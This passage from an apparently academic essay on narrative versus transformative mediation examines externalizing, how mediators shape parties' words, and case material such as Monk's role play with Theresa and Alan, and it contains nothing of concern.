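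Mediators therefore often suggest a name themselves. In Winslade and Monk's tentative model question, the mediator says that distrust and disrespect seem to be significant for both parties, and asks whether those names make sense or whether they would prefer others. Findlay likewise gives the client a right to accept or veto the name. The veto protects the client only weakly, because correcting a professional takes some confidence and agreeing is easy at the time. Two boys whom the deputy principal had sent to the counselor's office were unlikely to say that the fight had *not* crept up on them. If a party later uses the name unprompted, changes it or argues with it, that is much better evidence of agreement than a nod. Jerome did use "peer-pressure" unprompted, though a teenager would also expect a school counselor to want to hear that term.

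Even when all the words are the client's, the helper may choose among them. White noticed that a child could talk about both "beating Mr Mischief" and getting his own life back from Mr Mischief. White usually used the second phrase in his questions because he worried about repeating the language of battle and competition. He acknowledged playing "a significant role" in the selection. A mediator who keeps strictly to the parties' vocabulary still decides which of their words to repeat. If the parties don't notice that choice, they have no obvious way to veto it.

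A mediator might also insist on a particular name for the problem. White came fairly close to this as a therapist in an early 1990s session transcribed by Semeschuk (2022) in *The Michael White Archive*. A young woman, Julie, told him that her partner, Jason, always turned up where she was going out with friends, and that this "really shouldn't bother me". White replied that it would bother anybody. He introduced the term "power tactics" for Jason's violence, insults and abrupt switches between hating and loving her, and told her that inconsistency was a tactic of control. He checked his summary of the effects with her, and she agreed with it, but he didn't offer "power tactics" as one name among several. He said afterwards that he was "certainly not neutral about abuse".

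White had good grounds for telling Julie what he thought was happening, and it is hard to wish he had been more tentative. She had partly accepted an account in which Jason's behavior was normal and her discomfort was unreasonable, so if White had waited for her to name the problem, she might have described it in Jason's terms. But Jason wasn't in the room. With both of them present, a mediator who insisted on "power tactics" would be deciding part of the dispute against Jason while appearing only to describe it. Insisting on "the tension between you" would favor him in the same way.

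### Whether externalizing excuses people who do harm

Critics of externalizing worry about phrases like "the tension between you." If a man has broken his wife's jaw and the mediator asks what anger has done to the two of them, the question describes both as people affected by anger and leaves out what he did to her.

Evidence from court, where far more is at stake than in most mediations, suggests that explanations can work this way. *Telling It Like It Isn't* examined how judges accounted for assaults in their reasons for verdicts and sentences. The judges cited causes such as alcohol, stress, upbringing, emotional state and loss of control, which are similar to saying "the anger took over". The researchers counted 97% of the causes that judges cited as concealing the violence and reducing the offender's responsibility.

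But many of the judges' explanations, such as character and psychopathology, put the cause inside the man, which externalizing is supposed to avoid. White opposed such explanations too. In another recording that Semeschuk transcribes, he says that he dislikes anger-control groups for violent men because they reinforce the theory that men have aggression inside them. So a man can escape responsibility by locating the cause either inside or outside himself, if the account no longer presents the violence as something he did.

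Carey and Russell answer this objection by saying that externalizing must never separate people from their actions or the effects of those actions. Naming "violence" or "abuse" as the problem isn't enough, they say. The therapist should also look for the ideas and practices that sustain the violence, such as "notions of superiority" or "acts of control", and trace their effects on everyone involved. The man who has been violent then has to take a position on these ideas and practices.

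White's *The Responsibilities* shows how externalizing could work with a man who abuses women. White assumes that the man learned his techniques from other men, so White calls him a recruit and an accomplice, but still holds him individually responsible for what he did. The man first lists, in general terms, the ways a man could dominate a woman if he wanted to. He then says which of these he has used and rates how far he has used them from 1 to 10. Next he works through the consequences, first in general and then for the people he has hurt. He has to propose specific ways to make amends and revise any that don't suit the woman. The safety of women and children comes first throughout, and the process goes ahead only if the woman wants it.

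This answers the charge that externalizing must excuse people. A man can choose whether to act on what he grew up hearing about women, even though he didn't choose to hear it. White leaves responsibility until the end, though, because he thinks a man can't take responsibility for abuse while he sees himself as an "abusive man". That is plausible, since people who think something is in their nature may see no point in trying to change it. But White offers no evidence for it, and some men will presumably keep discussing male culture to put off taking responsibility.

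Being responsible for one's relation to a problem is also different from being responsible for an act. When Jerome apologizes by saying "I shouldn't let other people peer-pressure me," he does accept responsibility for how he responds to his friends, and that may be just what he needs for next time, but he doesn't apologize for grabbing Jackson. Williams could have brought the conversation back to the act by asking, "When the pressure was on, what did you do?" This question keeps the externalized name and makes Jerome the subject of the verb again.

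White's reply also depends on conditions that most mediations lack. The work takes place mainly with the man, with safeguards for the woman and other people to represent her if necessary. A mediator usually puts both parties in one room and asks them the same questions. Winslade and Monk list abuse, along with betrayal and distrust, among the themes a mediator can externalize. They write that they don't ask people to take responsibility for the conflict, and that people become more willing to change once they see that some of their suffering comes from their own narratives. That idea could be useful to the sisters in the bakery, but it would be dreadful to suggest it to Mary, whose former partner had stabbed a knife into the counter in front of her face.

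*A Meta-Perspective on Externalisation* (2008) sensibly proposes that externalizing is healthy when it relieves someone who has taken on too much responsibility. Julie was taking too much and Jason too little, so words that relieved her of blame could have relieved him of it too. White recognized this difference and, with Julie present, told the other therapists that "Jason is making decisions to abuse Julie", which externalizes nothing. A mediator who learns that one party has assaulted the other should speak that plainly, and should probably stop mediating. The technique suits disputes in which both people have contributed to something neither wants.

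### What researchers have tested

Externalizing is popular, and *A systematic synthesis of narrative therapy treatment components* found references to it in thirty articles on eating disorders alone. There is much less research on whether it works. Hilker (2005), in *Making Trouble for Problems*, reviewed the case for it and found mostly practitioners' descriptions and clients' anecdotes.

The largest comparison comes from a clinic for children who soiled themselves. *Family therapy and soiling* (Silver, Williams and colleagues, 1998) is a retrospective audit of the records of 108 children, half of whom received externalizing treatment and half the clinic's usual treatment. The externalizing group did better, but treatment was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

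*An exploratory study of the effectiveness of group narrative therapy*, published in 2012, randomly assigned fourteen girls aged 9 to 11 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder to narrative group therapy or a waiting list. Teachers reported fewer symptoms in the therapy group a week after treatment and again after 30 days. The trial was very small, and because the treatment was a whole course of therapy, it can't show what externalizing contributed.

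Only *When Sadness Comes Alive, Will It Be Less Painful?* (2017) tests something like externalizing on its own. In three experiments, people who thought of their sadness as a person felt less sad than people who thought of it neutrally. The researchers suggest that personifying the emotion made people feel detached from it. This supports White's idea that distance from a problem brings relief. It also lends some support to the critics, because if personifying guilt detaches people from it too, they could be less inclined to apologize.

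None of this research involved two people in a dispute, and there seems to be no controlled study of externalizing in mediation. To run one, researchers could simply recruit pairs of people with a real but minor grievance. Mediators would ask half the pairs what the argument has done to them, and the other half what they have done to each other. Afterwards, each person would write down what happened and what, if anything, they were sorry for, and the researchers would count how many people mentioned their own part in the dispute.

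## Building an alternative story of the relationship

Suppose the two sisters in the bakery both come to dislike what the checking has done to them. They still see each other mainly as a control freak and as someone who can't be trusted with an order. Externalizing has weakened that story but hasn't replaced it. The second half of narrative mediation tries to build an alternative.

### From a stray remark to a plot

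The mediator begins with double listening, or listening for a second story inside the complaint. Winslade and Monk, in *Practicing Narrative Mediation*, took the term from narrative work with families. *How to Work with Conflict Stories* bases the practice on the observation that people switch between stories all day, as they go from home to work or from one relationship to another, and that it rarely confuses them. Winslade and Monk treat these stories as a resource and see no need to make them consistent, because someone stuck in one account of a relationship may already have another to draw on.

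Say the younger sister complains, "She has never trusted me, not even when she was in the hospital and I ran the place for three weeks." Her complaint also reveals that the older sister left her in charge for three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with "never". Narrative practitioners call this a *unique outcome*, something that doesn't fit the conflict story. It can be as small as a phone call or a wish.

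One such event changes little, since the younger sister can say there was nobody else to ask. So the mediator asks what the event means to each sister, then looks for other events to connect it with. Winslade groups the questions by purpose. Some are used to find more exceptions ("Was there a time when the ordering was easier?"). Others invite one party to interpret what the other has said or done ("What do you make of her leaving you the keys?"). The mediator then asks whether this is a welcome development, and what it might lead to next month. If the answers are consistent, the sisters have a plot with a past, a present and a possible future. Winslade and Monk call this re-authoring the story of the relationship.

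Winslade treats an apology the same way. In a role play he mediated, Marlene had given birth to a boy whom Dennis expected to raise with another man, Mario, under an earlier agreement. Marlene told Dennis, without prompting, that she was sorry she had hurt him. Winslade asked Dennis how the apology affected him, whether it helped, and whether it helped with the partnership they would need as parents. Many mediators would have been relieved and moved on. Winslade regards an apology as the start of a new chapter that may or may not go anywhere, so he wants the parties to say what it changes.

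The last step is to write the new story down. *Developing a thera-poetic practice* (Penwarden, 2020) explains how narrative therapists use letters and certificates for this. In *My romance with narrative letters*, Ingamells (2018) recalls reading a letter aloud to Mere and Wiremu, two members of a family she was seeing. Mere cried quietly, and Wiremu said he would stop trying to be a "mate" to his son and learn to be a father. Ingamells described this in an email straight after the session, so the account is fresh, but it comes from the person who read out the letter. Writing to two opponents is harder, because each will search the letter for signs that the mediator has taken sides, and they can still reread a badly chosen phrase a month later.

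### Why the agreement comes second

Winslade argues that if people first have a story in which they cooperate, they will find terms quickly, and the story will last after they have signed. A problem-solving mediator can reasonably hope for the reverse, that goodwill will follow a deal. Winslade quotes the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa, who thought that belligerent bargainers might well start to collaborate once each side had "the security of a negotiated agreement". But when Winslade worked in the problem-solving style, he often found that the hardest moment came when people had to stop telling their stories and start proposing solutions. They did it grudgingly, because nothing in their story of each other supported it. Once they have a story of cooperation, he is happy to let them brainstorm much as a problem-solving mediator would.

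Building an alternative story makes sense for people who have to keep dealing with each other, since no parenting agreement can cover every sick day and school play. It is less useful when one party fears something specific that an agreement could rule out.

### An hour with Theresa and Alan

The fullest demonstration of the method is a role play that Gerald Monk mediated and Winslade analyzed in his thesis. Theresa has looked after her seven-year-old granddaughter, Rebecca, since Rebecca's parents separated four years ago. Theresa's daughter, Genna, left her husband, Alan, because of an affair. Genna died in a car crash a month before the session. Alan, who has had almost no contact with Rebecca beyond birthday cards and a few phone calls, now wants custody.

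Monk speaks of "caregiving arrangements" and never of "custody", a word that suggests one adult will win the child. He asks for the history. Theresa describes big breakfasts, homework at the dining room table and gymnastics on Saturdays. Alan remembers merry-go-rounds and teaching Rebecca to read, and says that Genna's anger made it impossible to visit.

Theresa replies that Alan takes the easy way out and would have fought to see his daughter if he loved her. In the same speech, she says she always let him talk to Rebecca when she answered the phone, and would have brought Rebecca to a park if he had asked. These last two statements are the second story that a narrative mediator listens for. Monk returns to it a little later, telling Theresa that at times she has been "very supportive of that contact", and asks how much room she and Alan each see for the other in Rebecca's life.

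It doesn't work. Theresa says that she is totally against Alan having custody and that he hasn't a clue how to raise a little girl. She is Black, Alan is white, and she asks who is going to comb Rebecca's hair. She would accept Alan seeing Rebecca for a few hours every couple of weeks. Alan wants something closer to an equal split, but suggests starting with outings for the three of them so that he can learn from Theresa.

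Theresa thinks this is too fast, though she can imagine the three of them "doing something on the weekend maybe". Monk replies that she is "definitely open for Alan to feature more prominently in Becca's life". Winslade himself points out the change in grammar, since Theresa had mentioned a possibility and Monk restated it as a fact. Theresa nods as Monk mentions her worries about the pace, but then says only that it's "possible".

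### Who said "not too late"

The most important shift comes soon afterwards, when Monk asks Theresa what Alan might add to Rebecca's life. She mentions his side of Rebecca's heritage and a male role model, and then the balance of having "a loving parent now that Genna's gone". Monk takes this stock phrase about what children need and asks whether she sees *him* as a loving parent. Theresa says she hopes so, but that he will have to demonstrate it.

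After a short exchange about distrust, Monk tells Theresa that many people in her position would have closed their hearts. He asks what Alan has done over the years to keep alive in her the idea that he has "the potential to be a loving parent". She had expressed only a conditional hope, but Monk treats it as a belief she has held for years and asks for her evidence.

Theresa answers that Alan and Rebecca were once very close and that "the potential is there for them to do that again". Her hope comes less from anything Alan has done than from the fact that he hasn't harmed Rebecca, and she says he now seems to be trying to correct his absence. Monk asks whether that is a desirable move. She says "It's late" three times. Monk replies that, given everything else she has said, it's late "but not too late". Theresa says it makes her angry that Rebecca has missed that time with her father. She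 then agrees with Monk that it's not too late for Alan and Rebecca to have "some kind of a relationship", though within limits because Alan has "messed up".

| Words | Who introduced them | What the other person did with them |
|---|---|---|
| "loving parent" | Theresa, about what Rebecca needs | Monk asked whether Alan was one |
| "potential" | Monk, about Alan as a father | Theresa repeated it, about Alan and Rebecca becoming close again |
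| "trying to correct that" | Theresa, about Alan | Monk asked whether she welcomed it |
| "late" | Theresa | Monk changed it to "not too late" |
| "not too late" | Monk | Theresa agreed and added limits |

(Alan had spoken of "potential" a few minutes earlier, but about himself and Theresa working together.)

Winslade sees this as the point at which Theresa steps into a new story. She does so with a sentence of Monk's, but the idea that Alan is trying to put things right is her own, and so are the limits. Winslade also remarks that when Monk asked about Alan's potential, the step was so small that Theresa could have looked churlish for refusing it. He means this as praise for Monk's skill, but it is also a reason not to read too much into her yes.

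Theresa did reject some of Monk's suggestions, however. When he next asked whether Alan's birthday cards showed someone who still wanted a connection, she called them a minimal effort and the easy way out. She said they had reminded Rebecca that she had a father who wasn't there, and that it would almost have been better for Rebecca to forget him. Earlier, she had used Monk's own word, "room", to disagree with him, saying she didn't think there *was* room in Rebecca's week for what Alan proposed. Since she rejected these suggestions, she probably meant it, at least partly, when she accepted one.

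Jackie, who played Theresa, said afterwards that Monk had chosen skillfully what to magnify. She hadn't realized that she had said anything about Alan's value to Rebecca until Monk reframed it for her. Her recollection doesn't show whether Monk noticed a thought she had overlooked or gave her one that she then recognized as hers. Craig, who played Alan, felt that for one moment Monk was "enthusiastically being my advocate". Jackie, whose character's story was changing, didn't notice the push and heard only a paraphrase of what Alan had already said.

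The session ended with a plan for a trip to the beach that Sunday, if Rebecca liked the idea, and another appointment to discuss her care. Theresa had conceded nothing on time with Rebecca. Halfway through she had been willing to accept regular visits, but by the end she had agreed only to ask Rebecca about one outing, which Theresa would also attend. Alan had come down from half and half to being "fine with going slow". Theresa had, however, changed how she talked about him.

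Near the end, she told Alan that she still worried he would eventually try to take Rebecca away from her. He said he had no desire to. "We'll see," she answered. This is the sort of fear Raiffa had in mind. A written promise not to go to court for a year might have increased her trust in Alan more than another question about his potential.

### What makes one story better than another

Monk was steering toward a story in which Alan becomes a father to Rebecca again. When he read the transcript, he wrote that his "own biases" were coming through, since he wanted Rebecca to have a chance to know her father again. He added that neither he nor Theresa had any idea whether Alan could be harmful. Winslade argues that mediators should be open about their values because none of them can be neutral. Monk was admirably frank with Winslade, but in the transcript as printed he never tells Theresa about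 his biases.

If the mediator's preferences will influence the new story, a separate standard for judging that story would help. Cobb (2013), in *Narrative “Braiding” and the Role of Public Officials*, offers one, which she calls the "better-formed story". Such a story gives every character, including the opponent, a legitimate role. Its moral framework goes beyond good people and bad people. Its plot has more episodes and subplots, which give context for what people did.

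These criteria are appealing because they concern a story's shape and can be applied without deciding which side it should favor. A story meets them if it regains some of the complexity that conflict removed. By that standard, Theresa's story improved. At first, in her telling, Alan was a man who took the easy way out. By the end, he had been close to his daughter, stayed away too long, done her no harm, and come back late to make up for it. He is still to blame in this version, but Theresa can plan a Sunday with him.

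Cobb's own example shows how the criteria can go wrong. In Amsterdam, a Moroccan youth stole a woman's purse from her car, and she drove after him and killed him by pinning him against a tree. Tension was already high after the murder of the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004. Moroccan residents saw the death as one more act of violence against them, while many white Dutch people saw the youth as one more Moroccan criminal. Officials refused a permit for a protest march, allowed a silent one, and stayed away from it. Cobb thinks they missed a chance to practice what she calls *braiding*, which means adding what each group respects about itself to a shared description of the problem. She drafts a speech in which an imaginary official mourns a young man who died before he could learn to live as his family would have wished. The official also regrets that families like his have struggled to raise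 children by their own values in the Netherlands.

The speech is humane and meets Cobb's three criteria fairly well, but it leaves out the woman and the car. The marchers were complaining that someone had killed one of their young people, and the speech offers sympathy for how hard it is to bring up children. Cobb had found something very similar in community mediation in the 1990s, when talk of a wrong turned into talk of a need. She says in a note that she only guessed at what the community valued, and she insists elsewhere that a braid must come out of conversations with the people concerned rather than be handed to them ready-made. Those conversations might well have put the car back in, but the criteria don't require it.

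The criteria also carry values. Someone who thinks that an opponent should have a legitimate role, and that a more nuanced moral view is a better one, already shares much of a mediator's outlook. That outlook is probably right for sisters who run a bakery, but for Mary, the woman in Cobb's earlier study who had a restraining order against her daughter's father, a brief story with a villain may be more accurate.

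The three criteria also omit accuracy, so a novelist could satisfy them with invented events. The person who was wronged should also still be able to find the wrong in the new story. In mediation, the other party can help with this, as Theresa did when she explained what the birthday cards had been like for Rebecca. A helper who meets with only one party lacks this check. Winslade discusses such work in *Narrative Conflict Coaching* and repeats Jones and Brinkert's caution that the coach's knowledge of the situation is incomplete.

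### How good the evidence is

The evidence for this half of the method consists mostly of role plays and of cases that its own practitioners chose and wrote up. Monk's session is the most detailed example. It was meant to demonstrate how to mediate between conflicting stories, but it was an easier test than it looks because the two players had settled the facts beforehand. Winslade had spent about fifteen minutes asking them questions in front of each other, so that neither would surprise the other. Jackie was grateful, because otherwise "we'd have conflicting stories or whatever". Winslade also told them not to be too easy on the mediator, but reminded them that any progress had to happen in this one session.

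The result was partly due to Craig, who decided to play Alan as a reasonable man and never asked for custody in the session. Jackie had expected him to ask, and said that if he had, she would probably have taken "a hard stance". Winslade, Monk's friend and co-author, judged the session by whether the parties shifted their positions in the conversation, which is what the method is meant to produce.

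The transcript is still decent evidence that a mediator's questions can alter how people talk about each other within the hour, because readers can see Monk offer a phrase and Theresa take it up, change it or reject it. It doesn't show whether the change lasts. Cobb thinks a new account of oneself needs "road-testing" in other conversations before it settles, and that people can feel unsteady in the meantime. Theresa never had to test her new account in this way, for example by explaining the beach trip to a friend who remembered the affair.

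In real cases, people have relationships at stake. The two New Zealand schoolboys, for instance, were still friends a year later. But the counselor who mediated between them co-wrote the account, and practitioners rarely publish sessions that went badly.

Kure and Winslade (2010), in *A Narrative Approach to Working with an Organization in Conflict*, applied the method at a Danish center that treats muscular pain. Kure interviewed all seven members of the team twice, sat in on staff meetings and ran a two-day seminar. The team prided itself on giving every profession's view equal weight, and most members offered their suggestions tentatively, as reflections. But Thomas and the psychologist Pernille preferred to speak as experts. Thomas knew from experience that a certain kind of patient needed help with exercises, but he felt he could only "peep like a bird".

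The article describes how to adapt the method to a group. Colleagues interview each other in pairs, asking about the problem, its effects and how they would rather work, and giving examples. Small groups then listen to a summary of each interview and respond in four steps. They repeat a phrase that struck them, offer an image of the speaker, say what the summary reminded them of in their own work, and describe how it has changed their thinking. The team then links the recovered events into a story about what it does well and what it values.

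Kure and Winslade diagnose the conflict and describe a procedure, but they don't report whether the conflict eased, and they say that showing these practices in action is beyond the article's scope. Their diagnosis is a little awkward for narrative mediation, because the tentative talk that silenced Thomas, with its respect for every perspective, is much like the talk that narrative mediators encourage. If Thomas was right about the patients, his colleagues needed to hear an expert opinion.

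The same article states that several studies have shown narrative practices to be useful in conflicts between couples and between neighbors. Winslade is an author of all four works it cites for this. Neither the article nor the thesis has a comparison group, so neither can separate the effect of the method from the effect of spending an hour with a patient and attentive mediator. Winslade acknowledges in the thesis that "no comparative claims can be established" and that the same shifts might have happened in problem-solving or transformative mediation. He still expected narrative mediation to produce them more effectively because it rests on a different theory. That is weak support, since two mediators with the same theory can get very different results.

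## How far a mediator may shape what the parties say

Gerald Monk was respectful to Theresa throughout their role play, but he still changed her "late" into "not too late". A mediator's attitude is therefore a poor guide to how directive the mediator is, especially since almost all mediators claim to respect the parties and most of them mean it. It is more useful to judge each move separately, and to call a move directive if it steers what a person talks about, how they describe it or what they decide, whatever the mediator felt while making it. How directive a mediator is can then change from one sentence to the next.

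### What a transformative mediator does and avoids

Transformative mediators have worked out their lists of moves in most detail. Bush and Pope (2002), in *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*, reduce the job to a few skills that are easy to describe and, they admit, hard to stick to. The mediator may:

- reflect, which means repeating what one party has just said in close to that party's own words, with the anger left in;
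- summarize a longer exchange for both parties, including their disagreements;
- check in, with a question such as "Where do you want to go from here?";
- stay out of the way while the parties talk to each other, and let silences run.

Suppose someone going through a divorce says, "I just don't know what to do. I'm afraid to be on my own." Many mediators would answer kindly that most people feel that way, and then return to the agenda. Bush and Pope call this directive, because the mediator has decided that the fear is ordinary and has changed the subject. A transformative mediator repeats back what the person said about being afraid and waits. The person may then shrug it off, ask for more time or say more about it.

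Transformative mediation strictly limits how far a mediator may shape what the parties say. The mediator shouldn't ask questions to gather information, or even to understand what the parties are talking about, because the parties already know. The mediator also shouldn't point out that both parents love their child, or move an argument about the past on to the future. Even a glance at the silent party when the other one finishes can pressure that party to speak.

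Since 2003, assessors have used a test of this kind to certify transformative mediators. *Identifying Practice Competence in Transformative Mediators*, by Della Noce, Antes and Saul, describes it. An assessor watches half an hour of video, writes down the mediator's moves and rates the mediator on five broad patterns, such as whether the moves support the parties' arguing and their decisions. The test lists more than thirty kinds of supportive move and more than thirty that count against the mediator. The second group includes ground rules, private meetings, interruptions and changes of subject. It also includes "normalizing" (telling people that their problem is a common one), "mutualizing" (rewording a complaint so that it no longer blames the other side), softening harsh words, and reframing, which here mainly means turning a conflict into a solvable problem or a position into an interest.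 Assessors also rate "you" above "I" and treat a "we" that includes the mediator as a mistake.

A lot of narrative mediation would fail this test. For example, the school counselor Michael Williams was mutualizing when he suggested to two boys that their fight had crept up on them. But Della Noce and her colleagues limit their standard to transformative mediators, and point out that good practice in one approach can be bad practice in another. Failing the test would show only that Williams was using a different approach.

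The three raters scored the same tapes separately and agreed 80% of the time, both on the five patterns and on whether to approve the mediator. Each rating had only two options, so guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, which makes the 80% less impressive. They also checked that mediators they already knew to be good at transformative work passed and that mediators of other schools didn't. So the test probably distinguishes the schools, but it doesn't establish that parties keep more control of their own accounts when their mediator passes.

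### The rule against supplanting

Bush and Pope say that a mediator fosters empowerment by "supporting - but never supplanting" each party's deliberation and decisions. This rule covers the process as well as the outcome, whereas textbooks usually put the mediator in charge of the process. The parties decide whether to take turns, what to discuss and when to stop. If a wife wants to talk about why her husband walked out and he refuses, a transformative mediator doesn't rule on it, and the couple next discuss whether to talk about it.

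The rule clearly forbids a mediator from picking the custody schedule. It is less clear whether a mediator may help someone finish a thought. Monk's question about Alan's potential helped Theresa deliberate, but it also supplied the idea she was deliberating about.

In *Self-Determination, Needs Satisfaction and Moral Growth* (2024–25), Bush defends the principle behind the rule. He notes that every school calls self-determination fundamental, while most mediators limit it in practice. He attributes this to what they value. Problem-solving mediators want people to satisfy their needs, and letting people decide for themselves is usually the best way to do that, since nobody else knows what will satisfy them. But people sometimes decide badly, and a mediator with this aim then has a reason to step in. For these mediators, self-determination is only a means, so they can set it aside when it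 doesn't work.

Bush puts moral growth above satisfaction. By moral growth he means having regard for both oneself and the other person when deciding how to act. Regard for oneself includes acting with clarity and making one's own decisions, which nobody can do for someone else. Self-determination is therefore part of the goal, and a mediator can't sacrifice it to reach the goal faster. Regard for the other person must also be freely chosen. Bush gives role reversal, in which someone has to argue or imagine the other side's position, as an example of how mediators pressure people to show such regard. He would presumably have doubts about Monk asking Theresa what Alan could add to Rebecca's life.

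He also makes a causal claim, that "any external control or influence would reinforce weakness rather than building strength". This goes too far, because people often come away from a friend's good question more decided than before. If all influence weakened people, a mediator's reflection would weaken them too, since the mediator hopes it will affect them. The narrower claim that taking over someone's decision weakens them is much more plausible and would be enough to support the rule.

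The argument from moral growth is stronger, but it will persuade only people who rank moral growth above a good settlement. Bush accepts this and says that neither kind of mediator is behaving unethically by the standards of their own outlook. His argument also makes it harder for a mediator to claim to have no agenda, because moral growth is the stated goal of the process and few couples come to a mediator asking for it. Bush can answer that the mediator leaves people free to grow or not, but narrative mediators say much the same about the stories they invite people into.

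### Decentred but influential

Narrative mediators mostly don't try to avoid influencing the parties. In *Micro dynamics in mediation*, the Danish lawyer and mediator Boserup (2014) analyzed the assumptions of leading mediators from three schools. Among the narrative mediators, he found the views that it is hard to believe a helper can be neutral, that influence is part of the process, and that a mediator will naturally emphasize some parts of people's stories over others.

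The best-known account of how to use that influence comes from Michael White. In workshop notes from 2005, reprinted in *Towards a decentred, politically influential, accountable and yet uncertain narrative practice* (Semeschuk, 2026), he advises therapists to be "decentred and influential". A decentred therapist gives priority to the client's own stories, knowledge and skills, so that the client has "primary authorship". White says that such a therapist can be as engaged as any other. The therapist is influential by "building a scaffold, through questions and reflections", which helps people describe neglected parts of their lives, rather than by imposing an agenda. White treats the two qualities as separate. A therapist who hands out advice is influential but centred, while one who only nods may be decentred but have little influence.

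White also thought decentring was good for therapists. In the chapter *The ethic of collaboration and Decentred practice* (2020, first published in 1997), White blames therapist-centredness for much of the profession's fatigue and burnout.

White developed the stance in reply to an ideal of neutrality that a group of family therapists in Milan had made popular. His colleague Karl Tomm, whom Semeschuk quotes, points out that neutrality had once been a radical idea, because psychiatrists at the time were used to telling people how to live. White didn't want the word for his own work. He once compared a narrative therapist to an investigative reporter, and when someone in the audience objected that reporters are neutral, he brought up Woodward and Bernstein, who exposed the Watergate scandal, and added, "There's no neutrality in my position."

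Semeschuk searched all of White's published writings and found that he used "decentred" by itself more than forty times and joined it to "influential" in only two places. She thinks this may explain why many of the practitioners she talked to treated being decentred as the whole ethic. Leaving out "influential" is convenient for helpers, because those who claim only to be decentred no longer have to account for their influence.

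The family therapist Salvador Minuchin thought White did a lot to shape what people said. He called one of White's sessions masterful but said "it was like watching a sheep dog at work", with White's questions herding people toward the more positive story he wanted for them. Minuchin added that everybody does this, himself included. White replied that he didn't recognize his work in this description. More importantly, he argued that if we treat all uses of a therapist's power as equal, we can't tell the more imposing ones from the less imposing ones, and therapists have no reason to improve. This is also the right answer to a narrative mediator who justifies a heavy-handed question by saying that influence is unavoidable.

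White's stance doesn't provide a way to measure imposition, though. In a recording that Semeschuk transcribes in her thesis, Julie, the young woman whose partner was abusing her, mentioned that she had stopped being blonde on Monday. She laughed as she said she had known Jason wouldn't like it. White asked if she had decided that it would be "your hair and not his hair", and she said yup. He asked when she had made that decision, and she said Monday. Julie had supplied the facts about her hair and the day, but White described them as a decision to take something back from Jason. She took up his description at once, complaining that Jason wouldn't credit her with the decision and thought her friends had talked her into it. Semeschuk places the conversation among White's more centred moments. Yet finding an event like this and asking what it means is standard narrative practice, so even an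 admirer can find it hard to tell whether a practitioner is helping someone develop their own account or pushing them towards the practitioner's.

Mediators face a further difficulty, as they do when naming the problem, because a dispute has two primary authors who want different stories. Questions that help a father describe himself as devoted may make the mother's account of his absence harder to tell. White's advice doesn't settle whose authorship comes first, leaving aside whether an injustice between them would justify favoring one. But he thought the people who live with a conversation's effects should judge them, and when he worked with men who had been abusive, he had women and children comment on the men's plans. A mediator could likewise ask each party, partway through, whether the questions are helping them say what they came to say.

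### Where the influence enters

Arguments about influence get easier once one asks what the mediator is influencing. There are five main possibilities:

- the topic, or what the parties talk about and in what order;
- the vocabulary, or the words they use for it;
- the judgment, or whether they see something as fair, normal, believable or welcome;
- the plot, or which events they connect and what they think led to what;
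- the outcome, or what they decide to do.

Most techniques work mainly at one or two of these points and leave the rest to the parties.

| Technique | Where it mainly has influence | What the party still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting a remark | Topic, because the mediator picks the remark | Corrects it, adds to it or ignores it |
| Summarizing | Topic and plot | Notices and supplies what is missing |
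| Checking in | Topic, if the mediator lists the options | Chooses what comes next |
| Staying out | Topic, which the more forceful speaker may take over | Almost everything |
| Normalizing a fear | Judgment | Can insist that the fear is unusual |
| Turning a position into an interest | Vocabulary, and through it the outcome | Accepts or rejects the new wording |
| Externalizing | Vocabulary and plot | Renames the problem and judges its effects |
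| Asking about an exception to the conflict story | Topic and plot | Decides what the exception means |
| Restating a hope as a belief | Judgment | Has to contradict the mediator to undo it |
| Proposing terms | Outcome | Says yes or no |

Both approaches leave the outcome to the parties. They differ most over vocabulary and plot, which narrative mediators shape on purpose and transformative mediators try not to shape. In principle, both also leave judgment to the parties, since a narrative mediator should ask people what they think of the problem's effects. But narrative mediators overstep most easily by making that judgment themselves, as Monk did with "not too late".

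Influence at one point can carry over to another. A mediator who speaks of "visits" and never of "custody" makes one kind of outcome easier to imagine without saying anything about the outcome. Influence is also easier to resist at some points than at others. People can usually recognize a proposal and turn it down, but they rarely notice that the mediator never came back to something they said twenty minutes ago.

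### Whether a faithful summary selects

If that is right, transformative mediators have influence too, because they have to decide which points to return to. Bush and Pope deny this, writing that a summarizing mediator "does not select from what has been said" and drops no issues. Susan, a fictional client they use to illustrate the approach, compares her mediator to someone holding up a mirror.

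The claim can't be literally true, because a mediator can fit half an hour of argument into two minutes only by leaving most of it out. Bush and Pope might mean that the summary keeps every issue and drops only the repetition, but the mediator would still have to decide what counts as an issue. They also recommend summaries that highlight the parties' differences and choices, which gives those more weight than the rest. Della Noce and colleagues ask for summaries that include the "important" topics, so the mediator has to judge which topics are important.

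Della Noce and her colleagues' own examples show mediators selecting what the parties talk about. Anne and Bill, who were working out how to support themselves and their children in two households, had discussed a proposal for about twenty turns. The mediator acknowledged that they had details to discuss, but didn't want to "let drop" some earlier comments about the philosophy behind the proposal. Anne, the mediator said, seemed to want a standard of living at which she wouldn't feel short-changed. Anne cut in, "I have no income. I'm in school." Della Noce and her colleagues present this as a good example of reminding people of their own power to act. It may well have been good mediation, but the mediator had brought back the philosophy behind the proposal and put off its details.

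In another of their examples, a mediator tells a couple "I certainly want to do what you want to do" and then immediately refers them to an outline of what people normally need to talk about, such as children and assets. Mediators can also add words when they reflect what a party has said. Bush and Pope offer a model reflection for someone afraid of losing their job. The mediator describes the person as worried about becoming "destitute", which seems to be the mediator's word, and, "to use your words", winding up on the street.

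A summary is still less directive than "not too late". Anne corrected her mediator within a sentence, and transformative mediators make that easy by speaking tentatively and letting people interrupt them. Theresa would have found it harder to contradict Monk. A mediator has to leave things out of a summary but can avoid adding a verdict. Researchers could measure how much mediators select by playing one recorded argument to twenty transformative mediators and asking each for a summary. If the summaries covered the same issues in the same proportions, Bush and Pope would be nearly right.

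### Karsten and Olga

Boserup shows both approaches applied to the same dispute, which is rare. He wrote a role play based on a real mediation and has run it many times with students from several continents. In it, Karsten and Olga separated eighteen months ago after twelve years of marriage. Karsten is a teacher who is active in local politics and likes to hunt and fish. Olga looks after children at home. A court gave Olga custody of their daughter Helen, who is 12, and gave Karsten custody of their son Dan, who is 9. Olga has appealed because she wants custody of both, and Dan still lives with her. Boserup prints a typical opening in each style.

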